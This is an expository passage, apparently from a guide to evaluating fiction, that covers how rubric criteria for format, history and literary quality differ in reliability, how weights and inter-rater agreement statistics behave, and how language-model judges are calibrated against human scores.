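A program can count the words in a smog letter instantly and get the same number every time. A grader needs a reference book to check the coronation in Story C. Nobody can look up whether an ending is earned, so someone has to read the story and judge. The checklist records each of these verdicts as a pass or a fail, but each is prone to different errors.

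Word counts go wrong mainly when the counting rule is unclear. Historical checks usually go wrong because the grader overlooks a detail. A grader who doesn't notice the coronation will pass the story, so careless grading makes H1 and H2 look easier than they are. Literary verdicts can be too harsh or too lenient, and two careful readers may disagree for good reasons.

### What code can check

*LIFT* (2026), a system for testing whether models follow instructions, divides the work between programs and a model judge. The programs check whether the headings match a given outline, whether the text is in capitals, and whether a particular word appears three to six times. The judge checks requirements that depend on meaning. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) splits the work similarly, using programs to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax. Each program gives a score from 0 to 1,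 and 0.5 is enough to pass. Story B might pass F1 under a rule that lenient, since it is less than 4% over the limit.

Even a word count needs a rule about which words to include. The instructions in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) exclude titles and subtitles and require the total to fall within a stated range or margin. The smog brief should specify whether the address, the date and any note after the signature are included. Otherwise a 780-word letter with a 40-word note could fail both F1 and F3 for one fault.

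Code can check only part of F3. It can find a marked heading or any text after the signature, but it can't reliably tell a postscript to the conductor's brother, which is allowed, from a note to the reader, which isn't. F2 is harder still, because a reader has to decide whether the story reads as a letter. A program can look for a date, a greeting and a signature, but a story can have all three and still read like an ordinary narrative, with a daughter telling her mother things they both know. A real letter might also start in the middle of a quarrel, with no greeting.

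Some demands that look like format rules stand in for something else, such as historical accuracy. One brief in Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, is for a story about a riveter on the unfinished Eiffel Tower. It bans the word "elevator" because the tower's lifts weren't yet running at that height. Code can enforce the ban perfectly, but a story that sends the riveter up in a "lift" would pass despite making the same historical error.

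### Effective weight

Criteria for literary quality, history and format also tend to have different pass rates, which changes their effective weights. A criterion's printed weight is the number of points a story loses by failing it. Its effective weight is how much it changes the ranking of stories, which depends on how often stories fail it.

To calculate it, score each pass as 1 and each fail as 0. If a proportion *p* of stories pass, the average is *p*. A passing story is 1 − *p* above the average and a failing one is *p* below it. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore

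*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The standard deviation is the square root of this. Multiplying the criterion by its weight *w* multiplies the standard deviation too:

effective weight = *w* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here are four smog criteria with the weights of 5, 3 and 1 used earlier and some invented pass rates.

| Criterion | Printed weight | Pass rate | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
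| F2 (letter form) | 5 | 98% | 0.70 |
| H1 (events) | 5 | 90% | 1.50 |
| L3 (cliché) | 3 | 60% | 1.47 |
| F1 (length) | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

L3 has about twice the effect of F2, although its printed weight is lower. F2 would need a weight of about 10.5 to match it. F2 still matters because the rare story that isn't a letter loses all five points. Effective weight depends on the batch of stories being graded.

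The formula ignores correlation between criteria. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives the full version, which adds a term to the total's variance for each pair of correlated criteria. Suppose ten criteria have equal weights and half the stories pass each one. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the four literary ones account for 40% of the variance in the total. If those four correlate at 0.5 and the rest stay uncorrelated, their share rises to 62.5%. A flat story tends to fail several literary criteria at once, as Story A does.

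Changing the printed weights may not fix this. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They found that a component's stated importance often differed greatly from its actual effect and that, because of correlations between components, often no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance. Beauducel and Kock give a formula that achieves the intended contributions exactly, but it can make some weights negative. A story could then lose points for avoiding cliché, which would be hard to explain to its author. For a rubric, it is more sensible to calculate the effective weights on a trial batch and check whether any differ unexpectedly from the printed ones.

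### What a Korean rubric rewarded

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows what a total score can hide. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature graded 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of them, and four models wrote the other 24 after being told to write at elementary, middle or high-school level. The rubric had 16 criteria and gave 40 of its 100 points to content, 10 to organization and 50 to expression, which included spelling, register and natural phrasing.

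The models averaged 71.79 points and the students 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Two formal criteria accounted for 44.7% of that gap, although they were worth only 15 of the 100 points.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to an essay | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
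| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative expression | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |

The students had the highest average of any group on the last three criteria, though the model Qwen2 tied with them on creative expression. But the readers agreed very little on these criteria: on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, single-reader agreement was 0.605 for the total score and only 0.09 to 0.19 for these three. For natural phrasing, one reader gave every model a higher average than the students, while another gave the students 4.17 out of 5 and GPT-4o zero. The study shows that the total came largely from qualities that had little to do with creativity, but the readers disagreed too much for it to establish that the students were more creative.

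The spelling scores also show that a criterion's effective weight depends on who is being compared. Model essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings, so the criterion could not rank one model above another, but it accounted for about a quarter of the gap between models and students.

The 50 points for expression do not explain the models' lead. When Park and Han weighted all 16 criteria equally, the gap grew to about 21 points, partly because creativity then counted for less. The models also led on most content criteria, including the depth and sufficiency of their evidence.

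The sample was small, with two student essays at each school level, and the models are old. The readers had helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed who wrote each essay while scoring it. Clear structure and formal register matter more in argumentative essays than in stories, so the same split might look different in fiction.

### A correlation of 0.836

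Version 4 of Mazur's story benchmark uses one rubric for both literary quality and the requirements of the brief. Eight craft questions cover character, plot, setting, impact, originality, theme, voice and prose, and the other ten cover how well the story uses each required element. A program checks the length separately before grading.

The model judges' scores for the two sets of questions have a correlation of 0.836 across 47,600 data points. Mazur considers the element questions easier to judge reliably, and takes the correlation as a sign that the craft scores also measure something real.

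There could well be a real link. A model that can build a plot around a broken crystal prism is probably better at plots in general. The two sets of questions also overlap, because an element has to fit naturally into the story, which takes craft.

The other explanation is a halo effect, in which a judge forms one overall impression and lets it influence every answer. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found signs of something similar when four model judges compared chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judges were probably not assessing them separately.

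But a high correlation between trait scores doesn't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) points out that good writers tend to be good at several things. In that audit of student essays, trained human raters' scores on separate traits also correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. An initial comparison, adjusted for the essays' overall quality, suggested that model judges might show more halo than people. A second comparison, in which judges and people scored the same traits of the same essays, reversed that result, and Sunkavalli considers the matter unresolved.

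Pooling the scores can raise the correlation even without a halo. Sunkavalli's 12 judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. If one judge gives mostly nines and another mostly sixes, craft and element use will correlate in the combined scores even if they don't within either judge's scores. Pooling scores for strong and weak models has the same effect, because the strong ones are better at both.

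*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) offers a rough comparison with human readers. Their scores for different qualities of a story had an average Kendall correlation of 0.41, and relevance to the prompt was only weakly related to the other qualities. Kendall correlations are usually lower than Pearson correlations, so if Mazur's 0.836 is a Pearson correlation and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, it would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.63. That is still higher than the human average, though relevance to a prompt isn't quite the same as making good use of ten elements. The human correlations also rose when the researchers compared whole writing systems instead of single stories, which fits the point about pooling.

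Several tests would help separate the explanations:

- **Look within one judge and one model.** This removes differences in severity between judges and in ability between models. Mazur's correlation report includes these figures separately.
- **Use different judges for the two sets of questions.** If one judge's craft scores still predict another's element scores, a halo in either judge's mind can't be the whole explanation. They might still share a bias, such as a liking for ornate prose.
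- **Ask each question separately.** Sunkavalli found that this roughly halved the halo measure among six cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate questions for the same reason.
- **Change one thing in the story.** If somebody replaces the required object with a different one and leaves the prose alone, the score for that object should fall and the score for voice should barely move.

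The last test is the most convincing because the editor knows exactly what changed. For the smog stories, the editor could simply replace Story B's transistor radio with a valve radio. H2 should then change from fail to pass, and the verdict on the conductor's voice should stay the same.

### Instructions given one at a time

Singh and colleagues scored adherence to the brief separately from writing quality, and the two did not always rise or fall together. They gave six open models 160 story briefs in two ways, either with the whole brief at once or in five to nine steps with a new draft after each. A model judge graded only the final story. It scored adherence as the average over a checklist of the brief's requirements and rated five aspects of the writing from 1 to 5.

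Giving the instructions in steps rather than all at once lowered adherence from 0.852 to 0.742, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rating for structure and coherence from 3.23 to 2.76. To check whether the stories got worse because they met fewer requirements, Singh and colleagues looked at the 180 pairs of stories, out of 960, in which both versions met the same share of the requirements. The table shows how much higher the all-at-once version scored.

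| Quality | All pairs | Pairs with equal adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | +0.48 | +0.24 |
| Craft | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Genre effectiveness | +0.23 | −0.13 |
| Characterization | +0.05 | −0.23 |
| Originality | −0.08 | −0.36 |

Half of the structural gap remained, the craft gap disappeared, and the step-by-step version did better on the other three qualities. A story can therefore include everything on the list and still fit together badly.

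One of the briefs illustrates a possible reason. The first two steps ask for a story about an android maintenance worker who believes she is the last human alive. The model isn't told until the fifth step that the story must reveal she isn't human, and that a broken memory chip explains her mistake. It can then add a paragraph revealing this and pass the checklist, even if the earlier scenes do nothing to prepare for it. A model given this requirement at the start could have planted clues. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

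The equal-adherence comparison is only suggestive, because two stories can meet the same share of requirements without meeting the same ones, and the 180 pairs may be unusual in other ways. In a separate check, three volunteers rated 50 of the 960 pairs and also preferred the structure of the all-at-once stories, by 0.53 points. Unlike the judge, they slightly preferred those stories for originality as well, though that difference might be due to chance.

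Singh and colleagues also combine the two main measures into a single score called Creative Integrity:

adherence × (structure rating − 1) ÷ 4

When the two scores are multiplied, a story that is very poor on either measure gets a low combined score, however well it does on the other. The average fell from 0.488 to 0.347. The combined score is a useful summary, but it doesn't show which part failed. A story that meets every requirement and gets 3 for structure scores 0.5, and so does one that meets two thirds of them and gets 4, although the first writer needs help with plotting and the second with following the brief. Singh and colleagues therefore report both parts alongside the combined score.

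### Three scores, a gate or one total

To deal with the mixture, a grader could make format a gate, keep one total and show what went into it, or report separate scores for format, history and literary quality. In the gate column below, a story that fails any format criterion scores 0. Any other story's score is the share of the seven non-format criteria that it passes.

| | Format | History | Literary | Total | Format gate |
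|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Story B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/4 | 7 | 0 |
| Story C | 3/3 | 2/3 | 4/4 | 9 | 0.86 |

With separate scores, Story C ranks above Story B however the groups are weighted, because it scores higher on format and the same on the other two. (This assumes that the coronation and the radio are equally bad mistakes.) The scores don't settle whether A's accuracy makes up for its dullness, but they show the reader that this is the choice. However, people will probably average the scores anyway. If each group counts for a third, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.67, so the dull letter ranks higher. Equal weighting also reduces literary quality from four tenths of the total to a third, without anybody deciding that it should.

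The case for a format gate is that code can apply it easily and consistently. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use something similar in *RLMR* to train models on creative writing. One model scores the quality of each answer, and another checks whether it meets every constraint, such as a word limit or a required opening. They argue that a fixed average of the two is hard to get right because quality scores vary continuously while the constraint check is pass or fail, which is the problem of effective weight again.

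To solve this, Liao and colleagues subtract enough from the score of any answer that breaks a constraint to put it below its group's average. Suppose three answers have quality scores that total 19, and the one that breaks a constraint has 8. Subtracting 4 leaves it with 4 and lowers the group's average to 5. Training then pushes the model away from that answer, however well written it was. Across four models and four benchmarks, this did better than a 50/50 average in 15 of 16 comparisons. But they didn't try any other fixed weight, and one might have come closer.

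The paper justifies the strict check by saying that partly meeting the constraints is, in practice, the same as failing them. That seems too strong. In one of its examples, a doctor has to answer a patient's thank-you letter using an exact opening and closing sentence. A model trained on quality alone wrote a warm letter without the required opening and got 3 points. A model trained on the plain average included both sentences but wrote formulaic text between them, and got 2. The strict check would have ranked the second letter higher.

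Story B has the same problem. It scores 0 for faults that an editor could fix in minutes, while Story A gets 0.57. The code would be better used to check each story before grading and send back any that fail, with a message such as "cut at least 30 words". The grader can then compare the corrected stories on history and literary quality. If the purpose is to test how well a model follows instructions, the first attempt's format score should still be recorded separately.

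The third option, a total with its breakdown, is the easiest to add to an existing rubric. A reader who sees that A's seven points are 3 + 3 + 1 and B's are 1 + 2 + 4 won't mistake them for similar stories. Park and Han recommend also showing where scores approach the maximum and where readers disagree. The breakdown doesn't change the ranking, though, so it doesn't help anyone who uses only the total.

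Some uses do require a single number. A magazine with one free page has to choose one story, a leaderboard has to rank its entries, and a training method that rewards each story with a score has to combine everything into that score. For these purposes, the builder should choose the formula before seeing the results and publish the three parts next to the total.

The builder should also check which group of criteria decides the ranking. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the literary criteria have 16 of the 32 points, and history and format share the other 16. If a good model writes nearly every letter to length and gets nearly every date right, the history and format points hardly vary. The literary criteria, on which readers are most likely to disagree, then decide almost the whole ranking.

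## Measuring agreement between human raters

A rubric builder can find out how much readers disagree by having two or more people grade the same stories separately. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of stories on which they gave the same verdict. But two raters who pass nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither of them has read a word. Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, corrects for this:

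kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

### How 94% agreement can give a kappa below zero

Suppose two raters judge 100 stories on one format criterion and on whether the ending is earned.

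| | Both pass | Only rater 1 passes | Only rater 2 passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 94 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ending | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

On format they agree 94% of the time. Each rater passes 97 stories, so chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, and

kappa = (0.94 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418) ≈ −0.03

On the ending they agree only 80% of the time. But each passes half the stories, so chance agreement is 0.5, and

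kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Going by kappa alone, a builder might delete the format criterion as hopeless and keep the one about endings.

When nearly every story passes, chance agreement is almost as high as observed agreement. Kappa then divides one small number by another, so a couple of verdicts can change the result a lot. If both raters had failed two of the six disputed stories, agreement would have risen only to 96%, but kappa would have risen to 0.48.

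Real studies have reported low kappas even when raters agreed on most scores. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated summaries of legal cases. Kappa for one quality was −0.11, although the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an item on which raters agreed in 13 cases out of 14, and the same figure for an item on which they agreed in all 14. With perfect agreement, kappa is 1 unless every score is the same, in which case the formula divides zero by zero, so the second 0.00 must be a software convention.

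Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out both sides. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the verdicts, as if the raters had made them all at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things being rated are all alike. The format example gives some support to Kraemer. The raters failed six stories between them and agreed on none of them, so the data don't show that they can recognize a format fault.

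It therefore makes sense to publish the four counts next to kappa, along with separate agreement rates for passes and failures. For format, 97% of the passes the two raters gave went to stories the other rater also passed, while 0% of the failures went to stories the other also failed. For the ending, both rates are 80%.

Gwet's own statistic, AC1, could also be added. Its estimate of chance agreement is low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, and it gives 0.94 for format and 0.60 for the ending. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 can't simply be swapped for kappa, because it uses a different model of chance. Neither statistic can make up for a lack of failing stories, so it is better to put more of them in the trial batch.

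### Which statistic to use

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide for researchers who work with language, matches the statistics to the kind of grading. These are the ones most useful for stories:

| Statistic | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any set of labels, reported beside one of the others |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, pass or fail (or other categories) |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered levels; near misses count for less |
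| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more raters, categories, the same number of verdicts on each story |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any kind of scale, some grades missing |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, such as 1 to 10 |

Fleiss's kappa is based on agreement within every pair of raters. If two of three raters pass a story, only one of the three pairs agrees, so observed agreement on that story is one third. The statistic averages these values over all stories and then corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

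Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On a scale from 1 to 5, it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It also works with missing grades, which helps when panel members don't all have time to read everything.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the stories rather than from the raters. It has several versions. If one rater gives three stories 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 7, 8 and 9, the version for consistency is 1 because it leaves out the constant two-point gap between the raters, while the version for absolute agreement counts the gap and is 0.33. Consistency is enough for ranking stories, but with a pass mark of 7 the first rater would pass one story and the second would pass all three.

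Researchers often describe these numbers in words, such as "moderate" for a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60. James notes that the cutoffs are not universally accepted and that scores from different statistics are not always comparable.

### Why totals agree better than single criteria

Two raters can disagree on every criterion and still give a story the same total. If one passes the ending and fails the voice, and the other does the reverse, they agree on neither criterion, but each awards one point.

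Totals don't always agree better, though. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.4 on each of ten criteria, so that 40% of the variation reflects the stories and 60% is the rater's own error. If the errors are unrelated to one another, but the real qualities correlate at 0.2, the raters' totals will correlate at

(0.4 × 2.8) ÷ (0.4 × 2.8 + 0.6) = 0.65

where 2.8 is 1 + 9 × 0.2. The real qualities reinforce each other in the total, while the errors tend to cancel out. But a halo effect makes a rater's errors go together too. If they also correlate at 0.2, the advantage disappears and the totals correlate at 0.4, no better than a single criterion.

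The Torrance test probably falls between these cases, since experts' agreement averaged 0.41 on single tests and 0.69 on the total. The weaker agreement on single tests is a problem if writers are meant to use those verdicts to decide what to fix.

### Adding more raters

Averaging over raters works in a similar way. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used for over a century, predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability *r* of one rater and the number of raters *k*:

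reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one rater's reliability is 0.4, an average over five raters should reach

(5 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77

Ten raters would bring it to 0.87, so the second five add much less than the first five. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Ten graduates of the same writing program might violate both assumptions, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they all share.

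The formula also explains why published figures for agreement can look so different. The average of 13 people's scores may have a reliability of 0.9 even when the individual readers disagree quite often.

### What happens when nobody gives the readers criteria

The classic demonstration of how much readers can disagree is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, by Diederich, French and Carlton (1961). They asked 53 readers to sort 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

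Those figures make the disagreement look worse than it was, because a single eccentric reader among the 53 could add a grade to the list. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a fairer measure, though still low. Yet if 0.31 was typical, the average grade from all 53 would have had a reliability of about 0.96. How reliable the panel looks therefore depends heavily on which number the researchers report.

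Diederich and colleagues wanted to know why readers differ, so they let them grade as they liked instead of trying to make them agree. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences. The rest came from substantial agreement about which papers were good, plus five "schools of thought". According to Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, the five corresponded to ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor.

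Psychologists who study creativity have had much better results without criteria. Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, published in 1982, defines a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Cseh and Jeffries (2019) list its main rules in *A Scattered CAT*. The judges must know the field, work alone without training or discussion, see the items in different random orders, and rate them relative to one another. One set of instructions for rating stories told judges that they didn't have to defend their choices or "articulate a definition of creativity".

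Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, tried this on 103 stories that American eighth-graders had written for all sorts of assignments. Thirteen writers, editors, teachers and psychologists rated them from 1 to 6. The reliability of the average rating was 0.94, and it was 0.87 for a similar set of poems. (The statistic was Cronbach's alpha, which has nothing to do with Krippendorff's.)

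The researchers also picked three pairs of judges at random, and the two judges' ratings of the stories correlated at 0.76 on average. That may overstate how well the judges agreed, since working backwards from 0.94 with the Spearman-Brown formula gives only about 0.55 for a typical pair, though this is still well above Diederich's 0.31. Baer and colleagues suggest that the unusually wide range of creativity among the students made agreement easier.

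With this technique, experts can rank stories reliably without a rubric, at least when the stories differ a lot. But the judges don't have to explain why they ranked one story above another, so a writer can't tell from the score what to improve. And because each rating is relative to the batch, it can't show whether the best story in a poor batch is worth printing.

### Are literary criteria always the unreliable ones?

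In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took 143 criteria from books and papers on narrative and merged them into the five qualities of their Psychological Depth Scale: authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity, and how strongly the story provokes emotion. Five students of English or psychology then rated 97 short stories, written by amateurs and language models, from 1 to 5 on each quality. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.72 and was at least 0.70 for every quality, which is high for qualities that depend so much on the reader.

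The Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 may be too high. A follow-up, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), re-analyzed the same ratings and found an intraclass correlation of only 0.24 for a single reader and 0.60 for the average of five. Alpha measures agreement between individual readers, so it should normally be close to the single-reader figure. It is hard to see how both 0.72 and 0.24 can be right. When planning a panel, it is safer to assume 0.24, which would mean using 13 readers to reach a reliability of 0.8.

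The follow-up also had seven new readers choose between the two stories in each of 60 pairs, all written by stronger models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Alpha fell to 0.07, and two readers made the same choice only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was low because most of the pairs were close, not because the readers were careless. They took several minutes over a typical pair, and all seven agreed on three pairs where one story was clearly better.

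In a study of stories based on Persian proverbs, raters agreed more about creativity than about fluency. Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, had three graduate students rate 80 children's stories, half written by people and half by GPT-4.1. The intraclass correlation for the three raters' average score was 0.83 for creativity, 0.88 for how well the story conveyed the proverb's meaning, and 0.48 for fluency, which covered grammar and readability.

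Habibzadeh and colleagues explain that modern models rarely make outright grammatical mistakes, so ratings of fluency end up reflecting preferences about style. Much the same problem arises when nearly everything passes, because with few real errors to find, the scores mostly reflect the raters' taste.

These results are on a common basis, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and statistics. The figures with an asterisk come from the Spearman-Brown formula.

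| Study | What readers judged | One reader | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habibzadeh and colleagues | Creativity of proverb stories | 0.62* | 0.83 (3 readers) |
| Baer and colleagues | Creativity of school stories | 0.55* | 0.94 (13) |
| Diederich and colleagues | General merit of essays | 0.31 | 0.96* (53) |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues, re-analyzed | Psychological depth | 0.24 | 0.60 (5) |
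| Habibzadeh and colleagues | Fluency of proverb stories | 0.24* | 0.48 (3) |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Psychological depth, close pairs | 0.08 | 0.33 (7) |

Creativity is at the top and fluency near the bottom, so literary criteria aren't always unreliable, though they often are. The three undergraduates in the Korean study, for example, hardly agreed about creativity at all. Reliability depends on the criterion, but also on who is reading and, above all, on how much the texts differ.

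This is a problem for anyone comparing the best current models, whose stories are likely to be close in quality. If one reader's ratings have a reliability of 0.08, it would take 46 readers to reach 0.8.

### Calibrating the raters

Some disagreement is avoidable, because the raters have understood a criterion differently. Calibration is the usual way to reduce it:

1. **Grade a trial batch.** Each rater grades the same 20 or so stories alone and quotes a passage for every verdict. The batch should include several stories likely to fail each criterion.
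2. **Discuss the splits.** The raters talk only about verdicts on which they differed, and work out the cause of each.
3. **Revise the wording.** The builder rewrites any criterion that two careful people read in different ways, and adds the disputed story as an example.
4. **Grade fresh stories.** The raters work alone again, on stories they haven't discussed. Only this round counts as evidence of agreement, because people who have just settled an argument about a story will naturally agree about it.

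Most of the effort goes into the second step. If one rater passes Story C on H1 and another fails it, the first has probably missed the coronation, and the remedy is a better checking procedure. If they disagree on L3 because a letter-writer says she is "under the weather", the wording of L3 is at fault because it leaves unclear whether an ordinary idiom counts as a cliché. But if one rater finds the bus conductor's jokes charming and the other finds them tiresome, there may be nothing to fix.

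Raters can settle their disagreements quickly when these follow a pattern. In the study of geospatial models, the raters' disagreements on the most disputed criterion were always between levels 2 and 3, so they agreed on the boundary between those levels before grading the rest. Harel-Canada and colleagues used a lighter process, with a practice session and short questions to check that the students understood each quality.

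Calibration may need repeating. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), whose tool *iRULER* helps people write rubrics, cite research showing that evaluators' criteria drift as they read more. Mixing a few of the trial stories in with later ones would show whether a rater has become stricter.

Diederich later turned the 1961 findings into a rubric. Many critics, including Broad and Haswell, have called the original study reductive. Haswell now thinks Diederich was misunderstood and meant the rubric to be a "common vocabulary" that helped teachers resolve their differences, rather than a way to score papers mechanically.

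### Agreeing on the wrong thing

A rubric builder can easily raise agreement by making a criterion worse. For example, the builder could define an earned ending as one that mentions an object from the first paragraph. Raters would hardly ever disagree after ten minutes' training, but they would pass any dull piece whose ending mentioned such an object.

This danger is one reason Amabile's rules forbid training judges. Agreement among experts is evidence of creativity only if they reached it independently, and raters who have been taught what to reward may agree only because of that training. Cseh and Jeffries note that some researchers allow non-expert judges to be calibrated, to bring their ratings into line with experts'.

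Untrained readers can also agree on something other than what experts value. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had 10 published poets and 106 college students rate the creativity of 205 very short science-fiction poems. The students' average ratings had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83, but only because there were so many students. With ten student raters, the reliability would fall to 0.58.

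The two groups' averages correlated at only about 0.22, and Kaufman and colleagues conclude that students can't replace poets as raters. Random error can't explain a correlation that low, because both averages were reliable enough that two groups with the same taste should have correlated at about 0.88. The students as a group seem to have had a consistent taste that differed from the poets'. Cseh and Jeffries report that novices and experts agree more closely on short stories than on poems, so the gap may be smaller for fiction.

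Before trusting a calibrated panel, a builder can ask a few good editors who have never seen the rubric to rank some of the same stories. If the panel's members agree closely with each other but hardly at all with the editors, the training has probably taught them the wrong standard.

### When the average hides a difference of taste

Suppose ten readers each give a story 6 out of 10. Another story gets 9 from five readers and 3 from the other five. Both stories average 6, but a magazine editor would want to tell them apart and might well prefer the second.

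*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* found differences of this kind. Together, the seven readers preferred the models trained to reason step by step 55% of the time, which looks close to indifference, but one reader preferred those models in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%. The readers also seemed to weigh the qualities differently, with some relying on engagement and authenticity and others giving weight to nearly everything. For six of the seven, the overall choice matched their choice on at least one quality far more often than random answers would. Seven people are too few to establish types of reader, but Diederich's five schools of thought also suggest that such types exist.

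Recruiting more readers makes the average more stable but won't settle such differences, because the average still depends on how many readers of each kind happened to sign up. A panel of six readers who love dry humor and four who hate it would rank Story B above Story C, but reversing those numbers might change the ranking. The builder should publish the spread of scores for each story and, where readers fall into clear camps, a separate average for each camp.

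## Language models as graders, and side-by-side comparison as the alternative

It can take dozens of readers to determine which of two stories of similar quality is better, and few benchmarks can recruit that many. Most use a language model as the judge instead, which can grade thousands of stories overnight without fatigue. But a model can make the same mistake every time, and some of the usual safeguards would miss it because they only check for consistency.

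### How to run a model judge

The cheapest way to grade a story with a language model is a single call in which the model reads the story and fills in the whole rubric, but then one answer can influence the next. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tried this with 11 qualities, including fluency and originality, in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. The scores rose and fell together so closely that the researchers couldn't use them to tell a polished but derivative story from a rough but creative one. They switched to one call per quality, in which the model saw only the story and that quality's definition.

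With a separate call for each of its ten criteria, three repeats and two judges, the smog checklist would take 60 calls per story. A builder could reduce that number by grading the format criteria together in one call, since a verdict on length is unlikely to affect a verdict on headings, and keeping separate calls for the literary criteria.

Many builders also ask the judge for evidence to support its scores. Tutone and colleagues' judge had to justify each score in 30 words or fewer and quote up to 20 words from the story. A program can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words are in the story, but it can't check whether they support the score. When the fault is an omission, such as the missing preparation for the typist's realization in Story A, the judge may have nothing to quote.

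A judge may answer the same question differently on different runs, so builders often run it several times. If it passes an ending three times out of five, either the ending is borderline or the criterion is unclear. But repeated runs only average out random error, and a judge biased toward stock phrases will favor them on every run. A panel of different models is meant to correct this, but it works only if the models have different biases.

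### Drift, missing evidence and mismatched scales

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with rubric grading by models. The model reinterprets the rubric while grading, so rewording or reordering the criteria changes the scores. Nobody can trace its scores back to the text. Its scale also doesn't match the human one, because it may grade more harshly or leniently than people do or use only part of the range. The paper's method, RULERS, has a stage for each problem.

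To prevent drift, RULERS has a model turn the rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about what counts as evidence. It then uses that checklist unchanged for every text. The checklist may reflect an odd interpretation of the rubric, but the interpretation is the same for every text.

Next comes the grading. A program splits the text into small units, such as sentences, and the judge marks each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites its evidence, which the program checks where it can. The score for one quality is

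sum of the marks ÷ (2 × number of items)

stretched to fit the rubric's scale. If four items about voice get 2, 2, 1 and 1, the result is 6/8, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The last stage adjusts the scores to match human ones, using 200 texts that people graded. A regression is fitted to predict the human scores from the judge's marks. A second step matches the distribution of predicted scores to that of the human scores, so that if people gave the top score to a tenth of the texts, the method does too. Both steps stay the same for new texts.

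This table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with human scores when it used each method, measured by weighted kappa.

| Texts | One overall score | Best of three other methods | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' argumentative essays | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
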